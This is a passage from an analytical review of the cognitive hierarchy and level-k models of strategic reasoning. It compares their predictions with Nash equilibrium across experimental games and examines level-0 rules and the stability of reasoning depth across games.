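The square root of the mean squared deviation measures the size of a typical prediction error. For Nash equilibrium it is 45 percentage points in the Cooper–Van Huyck games, 37 in the Arizona games and 30 in the Stahl–Wilson games, compared with 12, 10 and 18 for the CH model. The gap is much smaller in the mixed games, at 20 points for equilibrium and 13 for the CH model, and both theories predict well in the entry games.

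Camerer and colleagues also plotted the errors for each strategy to see whether the CH model predicts poorly where equilibrium predicts well. There are few strategies for which equilibrium is close and the CH model is far off. Where equilibrium misses by more than 50 points, the CH model usually misses by less than 20.

### What a ruled-out choice costs

Equilibrium looks far worse by log-likelihood than by squared deviation, but much of that difference is an artefact. A pure equilibrium has no step-zero players to account for stray choices, so even one of them gives the whole data set zero probability. In 82% of the 142 games that Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) collected for *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, every equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person chose.

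Camerer and colleagues avoided the problem by giving strategies outside the equilibrium a probability of 0.0001. The natural logarithm of 0.0001 is −9.2, so every choice that equilibrium rules out lowers its score by 9.2 points. Its score of −5,422 on the Cooper–Van Huyck games is equivalent to about 589 such choices. But equilibrium theory doesn't imply the number 0.0001, and a different number would have given a very different total. The next table shows this for the same 200 Arizona players.

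| Prediction | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium, 0.000001 on each other strategy | −608 |
| Equilibrium, 0.0001 on each other strategy | −405 |
| Equilibrium, 0.01 on each other strategy | −206 |
| Every strategy equally likely | −208 |
| Equilibrium, with 34% of players choosing at random | −123 |
| CH model, τ = 1.73 | −104 |

With 0.0001, equilibrium scores far below blind guessing, even though its predictions for this game are closer to the data. Mean squared deviation avoids this problem because 0.0001 and 0.01 are almost equally far from an observed share of 36%.

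A fairer benchmark gives equilibrium a free parameter too. It assumes that a fraction ε of players choose at random and the rest play the equilibrium, with ε estimated from the data, as τ is. In the Arizona game, the best-fitting ε is about 0.34, and the CH model's lead over equilibrium shrinks from about 300 points to 19.

Those 19 points matter. Equilibrium with errors assumes the same rate of random error for Row and Column players, so it predicts that 75% choose T and 17% choose R, when 92% and 36% did. The CH model can explain why Column players strayed from equilibrium more often, since finding L takes two steps of reasoning and finding T takes one.

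### Three games left out

Camerer and colleagues excluded three of the 12 Stahl–Wilson games when they estimated the common τ. Many people chose the equilibrium strategy in those games. In the model, players who reason one or more steps never choose it, and step-zero players choose it a third of the time, so the predicted share at τ = 1.5 is 7%. The model fits these games best at τ = 0, where the predicted share is one third.

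With the three games included, the best common τ for all 12 is also 0, according to a footnote in the paper. At that value nobody in the model reasons, and every choice is a guess. For 576 choices among three strategies each, guessing gives a log-likelihood of 576 × ln(1/3), or −633. The published −458 is better than that, so it can only refer to the other nine games, where guessing gives −475. With a common τ, the CH model therefore beat guessing by 17 points over 432 choices, and the typical probability it assigned to the choices people made was 35% instead of 33%. The 0.0001 device obscures how weak this result is, because −458 looks very good next to −1,823.

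Camerer and colleagues suggest two fixes. The first would let some step-zero players choose the equilibrium strategy, which would add a parameter. The second would let players allow for others who reason as many steps as they do, a version the researchers had already tried and found to fit worse.

Fitting τ to each game separately raises the log-likelihood in every dataset except the entry games, where it stays at −150. In the Stahl–Wilson data it rises from −458 to −360. But the model then has one parameter per game instead of one overall, and some of the estimates are hard to take literally. In one Cooper–Van Huyck game the estimate is 15.9, with a confidence interval from 15.4 to 16.7, which would mean that students averaged about 16 steps of thinking. In two Stahl–Wilson games the estimates are 11.3 and 6.5. The estimates for the Arizona games vary much less, from 0.88 to 2.29.

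### Equilibrium with errors

Wright and Leyton-Brown reran the comparison with the fairer kind of benchmark, a version of equilibrium with a fitted error rate like the ε above. They used 13,863 choices from ten sources, including the three that supplied the matrix games in the 2004 paper. They divided the games at random into ten parts, estimated each model's parameters on nine and scored it on the tenth, then rotated the parts and repeated the whole procedure ten times. Where a game had several equilibria, they reported the average score over all of them, along with the best and worst scores possible if the equilibrium were chosen after seeing the data.

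Equilibrium with errors, averaged over equilibria, still predicted worse than the CH model on eight of the ten sources and on all ten pooled. The eight include the Cooper–Van Huyck games, so the CH model still beats this better benchmark on the data where its advantage was largest in the 2004 paper. The exceptions are the Stahl–Wilson and Arizona data, where equilibrium with errors did better than at least one of the five behavioural models. Wright and Leyton-Brown found the Stahl–Wilson result surprising, and suggest that the subjects, fourth- and fifth-year students of finance and accounting, may have been unusual. Their version of the data also has all 12 games, including the three that no CH player above step zero can get right, which may also have helped equilibrium.

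On the pooled data, the fitted error rate was so high that random choice made up well over half of the equilibrium model's prediction. The equilibrium players in this model also ignore other players' errors, which quantal response equilibrium takes into account. Chong, Camerer and Ho (2005), in *Cognitive Hierarchy*, compared the CH model with quantal response equilibrium and found that the CH model fitted better or about as well, except on the Stahl–Wilson games with common parameters.

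### Forecasting one data set from the others

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ on four of their data sets and used that value to predict the fifth, to remove the advantage of choosing τ after seeing the data. The table gives mean squared deviations.

| Data set | CH, own τ | CH, τ from the other four | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl–Wilson | 0.0327 | 0.0416 | 0.0882 |
| Cooper–Van Huyck | 0.0145 | 0.0335 | 0.2038 |
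| Arizona | 0.0097 | 0.0237 | 0.1367 |
| Mixed | 0.0179 | 0.0215 | 0.0387 |
| Entry | 0.0005 | 0.0046 | 0.0049 |

The cognitive hierarchy model's errors more than double in the Cooper–Van Huyck and Arizona games but remain far below those of equilibrium. In the entry games, the model has almost no advantage over equilibrium, and both log-likelihoods are −154.

The cognitive hierarchy model predicts almost the same entry rates at τ = 0.73 and τ = 1.5, but different rates at values in between, which may explain its loss in the entry games. At τ = 1.2, a step-3 player expects nearly two of the other 11 people to enter the smallest market, which has room for two, so she stays out. Predicted entry falls from 24% to 15% there and rises from 76% to 85% in the largest market, close to equilibrium's 17% and 83%. Camerer and colleagues do not print the τ they carried over, but a value in this range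 would account for the tie. The model's success in the entry games is therefore more sensitive to τ than a comparison of 0.73 with 1.5 suggests.

### What the forecasts are worth

Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 that a theory which tells people how to play should do at least as well as they do without it. Camerer and colleagues tested this by calculating each theory's economic value, which is what a player would have earned by best-responding to the theory's forecast minus what the subjects earned on average. The maximum possible value is the gain to a player who knew how often people chose each strategy. The CH forecasts again use a τ from the other four data sets.

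| Data set | Average earnings | Clairvoyant's extra gain | Share captured, CH | Share captured, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl–Wilson | 195 | 48 | 26% | 10% |
| Cooper–Van Huyck | 586 | 78 | 71% | 39% |
| Arizona | 264 | 42 | 52% | 35% |
| Mixed | 328 | 380 | 35% | −4% |
| Entry | 118 | 58 | 17% | 3% |

The CH model captured more of the gain than equilibrium did in every data set. If the subjects had been in equilibrium, equilibrium advice would have added nothing, and the CH model's advice would have lost them money. The CH model's largest lead was over 39 percentage points, in the mixed games, although its lead in accuracy there was modest.

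A game from an experiment by Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx helps show why. Camerer and colleagues chose it because the CH model's advantage in this game is the median among the mixed games. Whatever one player wins, the other loses, so Row's payoffs are enough to describe the game.

| Row's payoff | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| **M** | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | −1 | −1 | 0 |

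The next table sets people's choices beside the two predictions.

| Choice | Observed | Equilibrium | CH model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row picks T | 33% | 17% | 25% |
| Row picks M | 29% | 17% | 25% |
| Row picks B | 28% | 67% | 50% |
| Column picks L | 13% | 17% | 8% |
| Column picks C | 4% | 17% | 8% |
| Column picks R | 83% | 67% | 84% |

R is Column's best choice against a random opponent, so every Column player who reasons picks it, and the model predicts its share almost exactly. T and M do equally well against random play, so step-1 Row players split between them. Row players at step 2 and above expect R and choose B. Both theories overpredict B, the CH model by 22 points and equilibrium by 39. The published shares for Row add up to only 90%.

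However, the two forecasts are very different as advice to Row. In a mixed equilibrium, each strategy a player uses must earn the same against the opponent's mix, or she would have no reason to randomise. A Row player who expects the equilibrium mix from Column therefore expects to lose a third of a point whichever row she picks. A Row player who trusted the CH forecast would have picked B, which lost only 0.17 on average against the choices Column players actually made, compared with 0.57 for M and 0.75 for T.

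A better forecast raises economic value only when it changes the best response. In the Arizona game, the CH model and Nash equilibrium differ widely in how many Column players they predict will choose R. But under both theories the best response is T for Row and L for Column, so the CH model's greater accuracy adds no economic value in that game.

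## What players who do not reason are assumed to do

Few players are at step zero, but the predicted choices of players at every higher step depend on how step-zero players are assumed to choose. Uniform random choice is a natural guess when the options are numbers or rows in a payoff table, but less so when some options have labels or positions that attract attention.

### One game under two rules

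In the 1990s Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller ran experiments with a game of hide-and-seek. A hider puts a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A, and a seeker opens one box. The seeker wins if the prize is in it, and otherwise the hider wins. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each box 25% of the time.

If step-zero players choose uniformly at random, the CH model makes the same prediction for the hide-and-seek game at any τ. A step-1 hider expects the seeker to open each box with equal probability, so no box is safer than another and she picks at random. Players at higher steps also expect random opponents, so they pick at random.

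Suppose instead that step-zero players favour boxes that stand out. B stands out because of its label, and the first and last boxes because of their positions, so the third box, the central A, is the least conspicuous. For example, suppose step-zero hiders and seekers both choose the four boxes with probabilities of 30%, 28%, 12% and 30%. At τ = 1.5, the model then predicts the following choices.

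| Steps | Share of players | Hider's choice | Seeker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | mostly B or an end A | mostly B or an end A |
| 1 | 33% | central A | either end A |
| 2 | 25% | central A | central A |
| 3 or more | 19% | B | central A |

Step-1 hiders hide where step-0 seekers seldom look, so step-2 seekers look there. Hiders at step 3 and above choose B, which only step-0 seekers open.

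Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, pooled six versions of the experiment, with 624 hiders and 560 seekers. The next table compares the pooled choices with the predictions under each rule and with a level-k model that Crawford and Iriberri fitted to the data, in which level-0 players favour conspicuous boxes.

| | First A | B | Central A | Last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiders, observed** | 22% | 21% | 37% | 21% |
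| CH, uniform rule (same as equilibrium) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| CH, conspicuous boxes favoured | 7% | 25% | 61% | 7% |
| Level-k, fitted | 21% | 24% | 35% | 21% |
| **Seekers, observed** | 18% | 21% | 46% | 15% |
| CH, uniform rule (same as equilibrium) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| CH, conspicuous boxes favoured | 23% | 6% | 47% | 23% |
| Level-k, fitted | 18% | 20% | 44% | 18% |

Hiders and seekers both chose the central A most often, and seekers chose it more often than hiders. The CH model with the new rule correctly predicts the most popular box but wrongly predicts that hiders choose it more often than seekers. In the model, hiders choose the central A at steps 1 and 2, and seekers choose it from step 2 up. Seekers therefore choose it more often only if players at step 3 and above outnumber step-1 players, which requires a τ of about 1.9 or more. The predictions are also too extreme.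 The typical error is 13 percentage points, compared with 10 for equilibrium, so in this game a more plausible step-zero rule makes the CH model fit worse.

The level-k model fits better partly because it is more flexible. Crawford and Iriberri estimated the shares at 19% level 1, 32% level 2, 24% level 3 and 25% level 4, with no level-0 players. Level-k beliefs also create ties between boxes, which spread the choices out. Level-2 hiders, for example, expect every seeker to open an end box, so they split evenly between B and the central A.

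### Opposite rules that fit equally well

Crawford and Iriberri also tried other step-zero rules. A perfect match to the observed frequencies would have a log-likelihood of −1,561.7, and equilibrium has −1,641.4. Under their preferred rule, step-zero players favour conspicuous boxes, and the log-likelihood is −1,564.4. It is −1,562.5 if they avoid those boxes, and −1,563.8 if seekers favour them and hiders avoid them. These rules contradict one another but all fit nearly as well as a perfect match, so we can't tell from the fit to these data how step-zero players behave.

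Crawford and Iriberri chose among the rules for plausibility. A player who reacts only to the labels has no obvious reason to avoid the conspicuous ones. The avoiding rule also requires an odd mix of players, with 36% at level 1, 9% at level 2 and 36% at level 3. When Crawford and Iriberri fitted each rule to one version of the experiment and predicted the other five, the differences in accuracy were again small. The mean squared deviation was 0.0034 for the preferred rule, 0.0036 for the avoiding rule and 0.0031 for the rule that differs by role.

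Predicting play in a different game is a harder test. In a card game that Barry O'Neill studied, each player secretly picks an ace, a two, a three or a joker. One player wins if both pick jokers or if they pick different number cards, and the other wins otherwise. In equilibrium both players choose the joker 40% of the time, but in the first round 56% of players in one role and 64% in the other did. Crawford and Iriberri kept the share of players at each level from hide-and-seek and assumed that level-0 players favour the ace and the joker. With these assumptions, the model predicts 56% and 51%.

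The rule doesn't settle whether the ace or the joker is more attractive, so the forecast was not entirely fixed in advance. Crawford and Iriberri reported two versions, and the other predicts 49% and 56%. Both predicted play better than equilibrium did, though there were only 25 players in each role. In a related five-option game with 10 players per role, no model fitted well.

### Does the rule carry over to related games?

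Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, looked for a test that didn't require guessing the rule level-0 players follow. They reasoned that if level-0 players react only to labels, those players should choose the same way in any game with the same labels. They used hide-and-seek along with a coordination game, in which both players win if they choose the same box, and a discoordination game, in which both win if they choose different boxes.

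There were 18 sets of four boxes and 18 sets of eight, and each set had an odd one out, such as "love" beside "hate", "detest" and "dislike". 200 students played hide-and-seek for £10 a game and 80 played the other two games for £5 each, with no feedback until the end.

The coordination game shows which option level-0 players favour, because players at every higher level choose it too. Coordinators chose the odd box most often in 35 of the 36 sets, so it must be the favourite. Given that favourite, the level-k model predicts the choices in the other games.

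| Role | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discoordinator | other | odd | other | odd |
| Hider | other | other | odd | odd |
| Seeker | odd | other | other | odd |

Players at levels 1, 2 and 3 each choose the odd box in exactly one of the three roles, and level-4 players choose it in all three. Averaged over the roles, the odd box should therefore get at least a third of the choices, whatever the mix of levels. Its share should also be the same with four boxes as with eight.

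| Share choosing the odd box | Four boxes | Eight boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators | 79% | 76% |
| Discoordinators | 23% | 15% |
| Hiders | 15% | 9% |
| Seekers | 28% | 25% |
| **Average of the last three roles** | **22%** | **16%** |
| **Lowest average the model allows, after errors** | **31%** | **28%** |

Both predictions failed. The averages were far below the minimum, and the shares for hiders and discoordinators fell significantly when the number of boxes doubled. The results were much the same for sets with emotionally neutral labels.

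Hargreaves Heap and colleagues say that their test covers only the level-k model, but the CH model also has trouble fitting these data. If the odd box is the step-zero favourite, every step-1 seeker opens it. At τ = 1.5, step-1 players are 33% of the population. Adding the step-zero players who choose the odd box raises the predicted share of seekers who open it to at least 39% with four boxes and 36% with eight. In the experiment, the shares were 28% and 25%.

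They also questioned how much the earlier success in hide-and-seek proved. They counted 18 possible patterns, defined by which box hiders favour, which box seekers favour and which role favours its box more strongly. Plausible versions of the level-k model can produce seven of them. In the Rubinstein experiments' coordination games, which used the same A and B labels, most people chose B, whereas the end boxes are the favourites under Crawford and Iriberri's best-fitting rule.

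Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replied that even a naive player can tell a coordination game from hide-and-seek, so there is no reason to expect the same level-0 behaviour in both. He argued that coordination games often trigger a different kind of thinking, called team reasoning. He also objected to counting patterns as if they were equally likely. A level-k model can explain why seekers favour the central A more than hiders do without assuming unexplained differences between the two groups, which equilibrium theories can't do.

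Crawford is right that the difference between hiders and seekers is hard to explain otherwise, though it was weaker in the new data. In the games most like the original, the seekers' favourite box was the counterpart of the central A, but hiders chose the end boxes slightly more often. Crawford defends the hide-and-seek model by excluding coordination games, the only games in which people's choices directly show the level-0 favourite. Without them, a researcher must choose the level-0 rule by intuition or fit it to the hide-and-seek choices it is meant to explain.

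### Focal points and team reasoning

A focal point is an option that people converge on because it stands out, even though the payoffs don't favour it. The uniform rule can't produce one, because if step-zero players choose at random, every label is equally good for a step-1 player and players coordinate only by luck. But if step-zero players lean even slightly towards the conspicuous label, players at every higher step choose it.

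Team reasoning explains the same behaviour without a step-zero rule. Each player looks for the decision rule that would be best for everyone if everyone used it, and then follows it. "Choose the one that stands out" is such a rule. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested the two theories against each other in two experiments. One strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so people may reason differently in different settings. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) points out that people may instead simply choose the best response to random play, which would also account for much of the data on coordination.

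Coordination becomes harder when players prefer to match on different options. In an experiment described in Crawford's lecture slides, two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if they matched. X was the more conspicuous label. When matching on either label paid each player $5, 76% chose X. In the other versions, player 1 earned more if they matched on Y and player 2 earned more if they matched on X. The table gives the share of players who chose X.

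| Bonus for meeting at one's better option | Player 1, observed | Player 1, level-k | Player 2, observed | Player 2, level-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| $0.10 | 78% | 70% | 28% | 30% |
| $1 | 33% | 30% | 61% | 70% |
| $5 | 36% | 30% | 60% | 70% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs cut the chance of matching from 64% to 38%. With this small bonus, most people chose the option that was better for their partner, and with larger bonuses, most chose the option that was better for themselves. The level-k model reproduces this reversal if 70% of players are at level 1, 30% are at level 2, and level-0 players choose the option that is better for themselves with some probability above one half.

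Player 1 then expects a level-0 partner to choose X with probability p. With the ten-cent bonus, X is worth 5p to her and Y is worth 5.10(1 − p), so she chooses X if p is above 0.505. With the $1 bonus, Y is worth 6(1 − p), so she chooses Y if p is below 0.545. The explanation works only if p lies between these two numbers. The idea that people lean towards their own better option is plausible in advance, but nobody would have guessed a range of four percentage points without the data.

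### A game with an obvious starting point

Few games make clear how step-zero players would behave, so researchers who apply these models to firms or moviegoers must choose a rule for each market. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11-20 Money Request Game*, designed a game to avoid this problem. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an additional 20 shekels.

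Requesting 20 is the obvious choice for someone who doesn't think about the other player. The best response to 20 is 19, which earns 39 shekels. If step-0 players choose at random instead, any request below 20 has a 10% chance of winning the bonus, which adds 2 shekels on average. Requesting 19 is then worth 21, more than any other request, so step-1 players choose 19 under either assumption. In the level-k model, level-2 players choose 18 and level-3 players choose 17.

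Arad and Rubinstein found that almost all their subjects used at most three levels of reasoning, and that making the level-0 choice more attractive did not lead people to reason further. In the mixed equilibrium, half of all requests are for 15 or 16, which would take four or five levels. The results are good evidence that people reason only a few steps, although models with noisy beliefs offer another explanation of the choices.

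Under the CH model, the same choices imply different steps of reasoning. At τ = 1.5, players at steps 2, 3 and 4 all request 18, because they still expect many step-1 players to request 19. Only players at step 5 and above, about 2% of the population, request 17. These predictions hold under both step-zero rules, but the predicted share of requests for 20 is 2% if step-zero players choose at random and 22% if they all request 20, so a researcher estimating τ in this game still has to choose between the rules.

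### Random choices that move together

When a game has more than two players, the researcher must also decide whether to assume that step-zero players' random choices are independent. In Fehr and Tyran's pricing game, where prices range from 1 to 30, Camerer and colleagues got the best fit by assuming that step-one players treat the other three players' prices as the result of a single draw.

If three players draw prices independently, their average has only about a 2% chance of rounding to 26 or more, because high and low prices tend to cancel out. If one draw sets all three prices, the chance is 17%. Nominal payoffs rise with the general price level, so the extra weight on high averages helps push step-1 players towards high prices.

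They defend the correlated draw by citing a known mental shortcut, that people treat a single case as typical of a group. The shortcut may well be real, but they chose where to apply it based on the data. The model's prediction for the stag hunt instead assumes independent draws.

Even with the single draw, the best τ is 0.6 in the version of the game where matching pays and 2.6 in the version where opposing pays. Fehr and Tyran note that misjudging others costs more in the second case, which may make people think harder.

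The random step-zero players may also contribute to the difference. At τ = 1.5, they alone would give prices a standard deviation of at least 4, but the observed standard deviation was 2.9 for one of the two cost types when players gained by moving in opposite directions. A τ of 2.6 fits better partly because it cuts the share of step-zero players to 7%.

### Finding the rule outside the choices it explains

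To learn where people's reasoning starts, Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski (2014) had people play a guessing game in teams of two. Before the final decision, each player sent a teammate a proposed number and a written argument for it, and so had a reason to explain the argument clearly. Most of those who reasoned about the other players started from an average near 50, as the uniform rule implies. But the players who did not reason about others did not spread their own guesses evenly over the range. The CH model uses the uniform rule both for what people expect from unthinking players and for what such players do, but the rule described the expectations well and the actual guesses poorly.

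Penczynski later used the same method in hide-and-seek games with labels like Rubinstein's. In the model he fitted, seekers reason at higher levels than hiders, and the level-0 rules for the two roles differ significantly in one of the six cases. Crawford reads the study as showing that a person's level carries over only partly between roles.

Wolff (2019) compares choices in games with people's "lucky numbers". The less uniform the pattern of lucky numbers is, the more likely it is to appear in the game data. Seekers in hide-and-seek rely on lucky numbers more than players in any other role, so even this habit seems to depend on the game.

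Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019) estimated the step-zero rule from choices in many matrix games at once. Their step-zero players are more likely to choose actions with certain features, such as a good worst-case payoff or a fair outcome, rather than choosing uniformly. Replacing the uniform rule improved predictions considerably. The new rule is still fitted to data, but its weights are the same for every game, so they can't be adjusted to suit a particular one. The features depend only on payoffs, though, and all four boxes in hide-and-seek have the same payoffs, so the estimated rule is uniform there and can't explain why people choose the central A.

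## How many steps people take, and whether the number carries over

Once a researcher has chosen a step-zero rule, τ is the only parameter left to estimate. If τ describes how people think, an estimate from one game should help predict play in another. But τ may just absorb differences between games, as the estimate of 15.9 for one of the Cooper–Van Huyck games seems to do.

### The Poisson restriction

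In a Poisson distribution the mean and variance are equal, so τ sets both the average number of steps and how widely people differ. When Camerer and colleagues replaced τ with seven separately estimated shares of people taking different numbers of steps, the log-likelihood improved by less than 1% in four of their five data sets.

One per cent of the log-likelihood is about 9 points for the mixed games and under 3 for the Arizona games. By the usual statistical test, six extra parameters are justified only if they add a little over 6 points. The Poisson form therefore causes no detectable loss of fit in the smaller data sets, but it might in the larger ones. *Cognitive Hierarchy* also reports only a marginal gain from estimating the share of players at each step separately.

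Part of the reason is that many games can't separate the higher steps. In the Arizona game, the predictions depend only on the shares of players at steps 0 and 1, so dividing the remaining players differently among the higher steps doesn't change the fit. In guessing games, players at most steps choose a number specific to that step, and there the Poisson form fit the newspaper readers' choices poorly.

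Estimating τ separately for each of the 60 games gives a median of 1.55, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. A τ of 0.98 implies that 38% of people don't reason about others, and a τ of 2.21 implies that 11% don't. In the two-thirds guessing game, the predicted average would be 38 with the lower value and 28 with the higher one. Most of the estimates have a confidence interval about one step wide, so sampling error could account for a good part of the spread.

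### The same person in different games

A group's τ can be stable even if its members' levels change from game to game. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested whether a person's level in one kind of game predicts her level in another. They had 116 students at Ohio State University play six of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's two-person guessing games and four new "undercutting" games, without feedback.

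In the first undercutting game, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from her opponent by picking exactly one less than he does, or by picking 4 if he picks any number above 4. Level-1 players choose 4, level-2 players choose 3, and level-3 players choose 2. Players at higher levels choose 1, which is the equilibrium. Georganas and colleagues assigned each student the level, or the equilibrium type, that best explained her choices. The table shows how often students kept the same classification from one game or family of games to another.

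| Comparison | Same level | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Undercutting family and guessing family | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |

Students' levels in one family of games did not help predict their levels in the other, and the same was true of their ranks. Of all pairs of students, 25.0% switched order between the two families, 22.7% kept the same order, and the rest involved ties.

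The problem may lie with the guessing games, since a level that hardly carries over from one guessing game to the next can't be expected to carry over to a different family of games. Only 14% of the choices in the guessing games matched a level's prediction exactly, compared with 49% in the original experiment. Georganas and colleagues suspect that their shorter instructions and the lack of a test of understanding led to less level-k reasoning. When they ran the same calculation on Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data, 41.9% of levels matched from game to game. Camerer also told them that, in the 22 games with mixed equilibria, a student's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in the second half.

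In *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models* (2024), Cooper, Fatas and colleagues tested whether people keep the same level of reasoning across almost identical games. They had 224 students in Valencia play five classes of game, with four versions of each. In one class, two players each name a price from 110 to 200. The player with the lower price earns that price, and the other earns a fixed share of it, either 20% or 80%. A level-1 player expects random prices, so she should respond only to her own share. A level-2 player expects a level-1 rival, so she should respond only to the rival's share.

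| Own share, rival's share | 20%, 20% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 20% | 80%, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 110 | 110 | 170 | 170 |
| Level 2 | 110 | 160 | 110 | 160 |
| CH step 2, τ = 1.5 | 110 | 160 | 170 | 160 |
| Average price observed | 131 | 133 | 157 | 164 |

Cooper and colleagues called a student strongly consistent with level 1 if both changes in her own share moved her price in the direction level 1 predicts and neither change in the rival's share moved it as level 2 predicts. They defined strong consistency with level 2 the same way, with the two shares' roles reversed. In any one class, about a fifth of the students were strongly consistent with level 1 and about 2% with level 2. Only one of the 224 students met the standard in all three classes designed for this test.

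However, this test is unfair to the cognitive hierarchy model. The third row of the table applies the model's formulas to the same game. A step-2 player responds to both shares because she expects a mixture of random and step-1 players, so she would fail the test for either level even if she always took two steps.

The study's statistical analysis avoids this problem. Cooper and colleagues fitted a model in which everyone makes errors, and some people keep one level throughout, some draw a new level for each class of games, and others draw one for each game. The two groups that change levels made up 89% of the population. A version with CH beliefs fitted slightly better and raised that figure to 92%, with more people changing levels only between classes. Random errors alone therefore don't explain the inconsistency, and people seem steadier within a class of games than across classes.

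### Counting steps without a step-zero rule

All these estimates depend on assumptions about random play. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland 2015) avoided them by using "ring games", in which the players form a circle and each one's payoff depends on her own choice and the next player's. The last player has a dominant strategy. The player before him can work out her best choice if she believes he will use it, and each earlier player has to reason one step further. Changing the last player's payoffs changes what each of the others should do, but a player who doesn't reason that far ahead has no reason to respond.

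Kneeland found that 93% of people were rational, 71% were also confident that others were rational, 44% were also confident that others were confident of this, and 22% went at least one link further in this chain. The table compares these figures with Poisson distributions, counting each link as one step.

| At least this many steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring games | 93% | 71% | 44% | 22% |
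| Poisson, τ = 1.5 | 78% | 44% | 19% | 7% |
| Poisson, τ = 2.4 | 91% | 69% | 43% | 22% |

The Poisson distribution fits very well, but the average is almost a full step above the recommended 1.5. The two step counts aren't quite equivalent, because a step-2 player in the CH model still expects some others to choose at random and may not act as they would if they fully trusted others to be rational.

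The classification doesn't carry over well between games either. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) classified the same people in a new variant of the ring games and in standard games. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) report in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* that, in an earlier version of that work, the correlation between people's levels in ring games and in guessing games was only 0.10.

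### A limit on reasoning or a low opinion of others

Someone who takes two steps of reasoning may be unable to take a third, or may think her opponents don't reason far enough to make a third useful. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016) used the ring-game data to separate these possibilities in *Bounded Reasoning*. They illustrate their method with two games that have the same payoffs for Player 2. The table shows those payoffs, with Player 2's choices in the rows.

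| | Player 1 picks a | Player 1 picks b | Player 1 picks c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| **b** | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| **c** | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Player 1's payoffs do differ between the games. Her dominant choice is a in the first game and c in the second, so if Player 2 is certain she is rational, he chooses a in the first and b in the second. If he thinks she chooses without any method, regardless of her payoffs, he makes the same choice in both games.

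Now suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that she is rational and a 20% chance that she follows an odd rule, such as picking the row that contains her lucky number. If her lucky number is 6, she would pick c in the first game and b in the second under that rule. He chooses a in the first game. In the second, he chooses c because it is worth 16 to him and b only 14.8. The change shows that he has thought about how she would respond to her payoffs, and his choice of c shows that he doesn't fully trust her to respond well.

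Among the people whose choices suggested only one or two steps of reasoning about rationality, 47% could follow the other players' reasoning further than that. Simulations of noisy choice did not reproduce this gap. The people who showed it also seemed uncertain about their opponents, which fits the mixed beliefs of the cognitive hierarchy model better than level-k beliefs.

There is also evidence that limited reasoning ability holds some people back. Jin (2021) used a version of the ring games in which players move in turn. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, ability limited about half of the people who stopped at the second or third order of rationality. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Alaoui and colleagues in which explaining the equilibrium strategy moved people to higher levels. People held back only by doubts about their opponents would have had less reason to change.

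According to Chen and colleagues, subjects in an experiment by Marina Agranov and colleagues (2012) played against one another, against graduate students in economics or against players who chose at random, and they adjusted their choices to the opponent. This doesn't prove that they had done more reasoning than they used against weaker opponents. Friedenberg and colleagues point out that people may put more effort into thinking when they face a stronger opponent.

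Chen and colleagues tried to hold beliefs fixed by having students in Taiwan play against computers they knew to be fully rational. The students reasoned more deeply than they did against choices made by people. Against the computers, 38% showed the same level in ring games and guessing games, 6 percentage points more than expected by chance. Against human choices, the match was no better than chance. Changing opinions about other people therefore explain some of the instability, but a gain of 6 points leaves most of it unexplained.

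### Thinking at a cost

Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta (2016) developed a formal model in which the number of steps a person takes depends on the game. She takes another step if its benefit, which grows with the stakes, is at least as large as the effort it requires. The number of steps at which she stops is the most she can act on. If she could take four steps but thinks her opponent takes only one, she acts on two.

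With τ fixed, multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the CH model's predictions, because each player's best response stays the same. The cost-benefit model predicts that players take more steps when payoffs rise and fewer when games are complicated. It also predicts that anyone who hasn't reached her own limit chooses differently against different opponents. Alaoui and Penta told players whether their opponent studied humanities or mathematics and science, or had scored high or low on a test, and found that choices varied with this information. Depth of reasoning also varied with the payoffs.

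Camerer and colleagues found early clues that the effort and reward of thinking affect how many steps people take. In a guessing game with an equilibrium of 72, estimated τ was about twice as high when the stake was $4 a round as when it was $1. The paper's text gives estimates of 5.01 and 2.51, but its table gives 4.90 and 2.00, with overlapping confidence intervals. In unpublished data, τ was about half a step higher at Caltech than at a nearby community college, and below 1 in games where players had to infer what others knew.

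Cooper and colleagues found firmer support for the role of incentives. They calculated how much more each level would earn than the one below it. Their model then let people who change levels choose a higher one when the difference was larger, which raised the log-likelihood from −8,201 to −8,113. Even so, people kept mixing levels in every game, so incentives explain only part of the variation.

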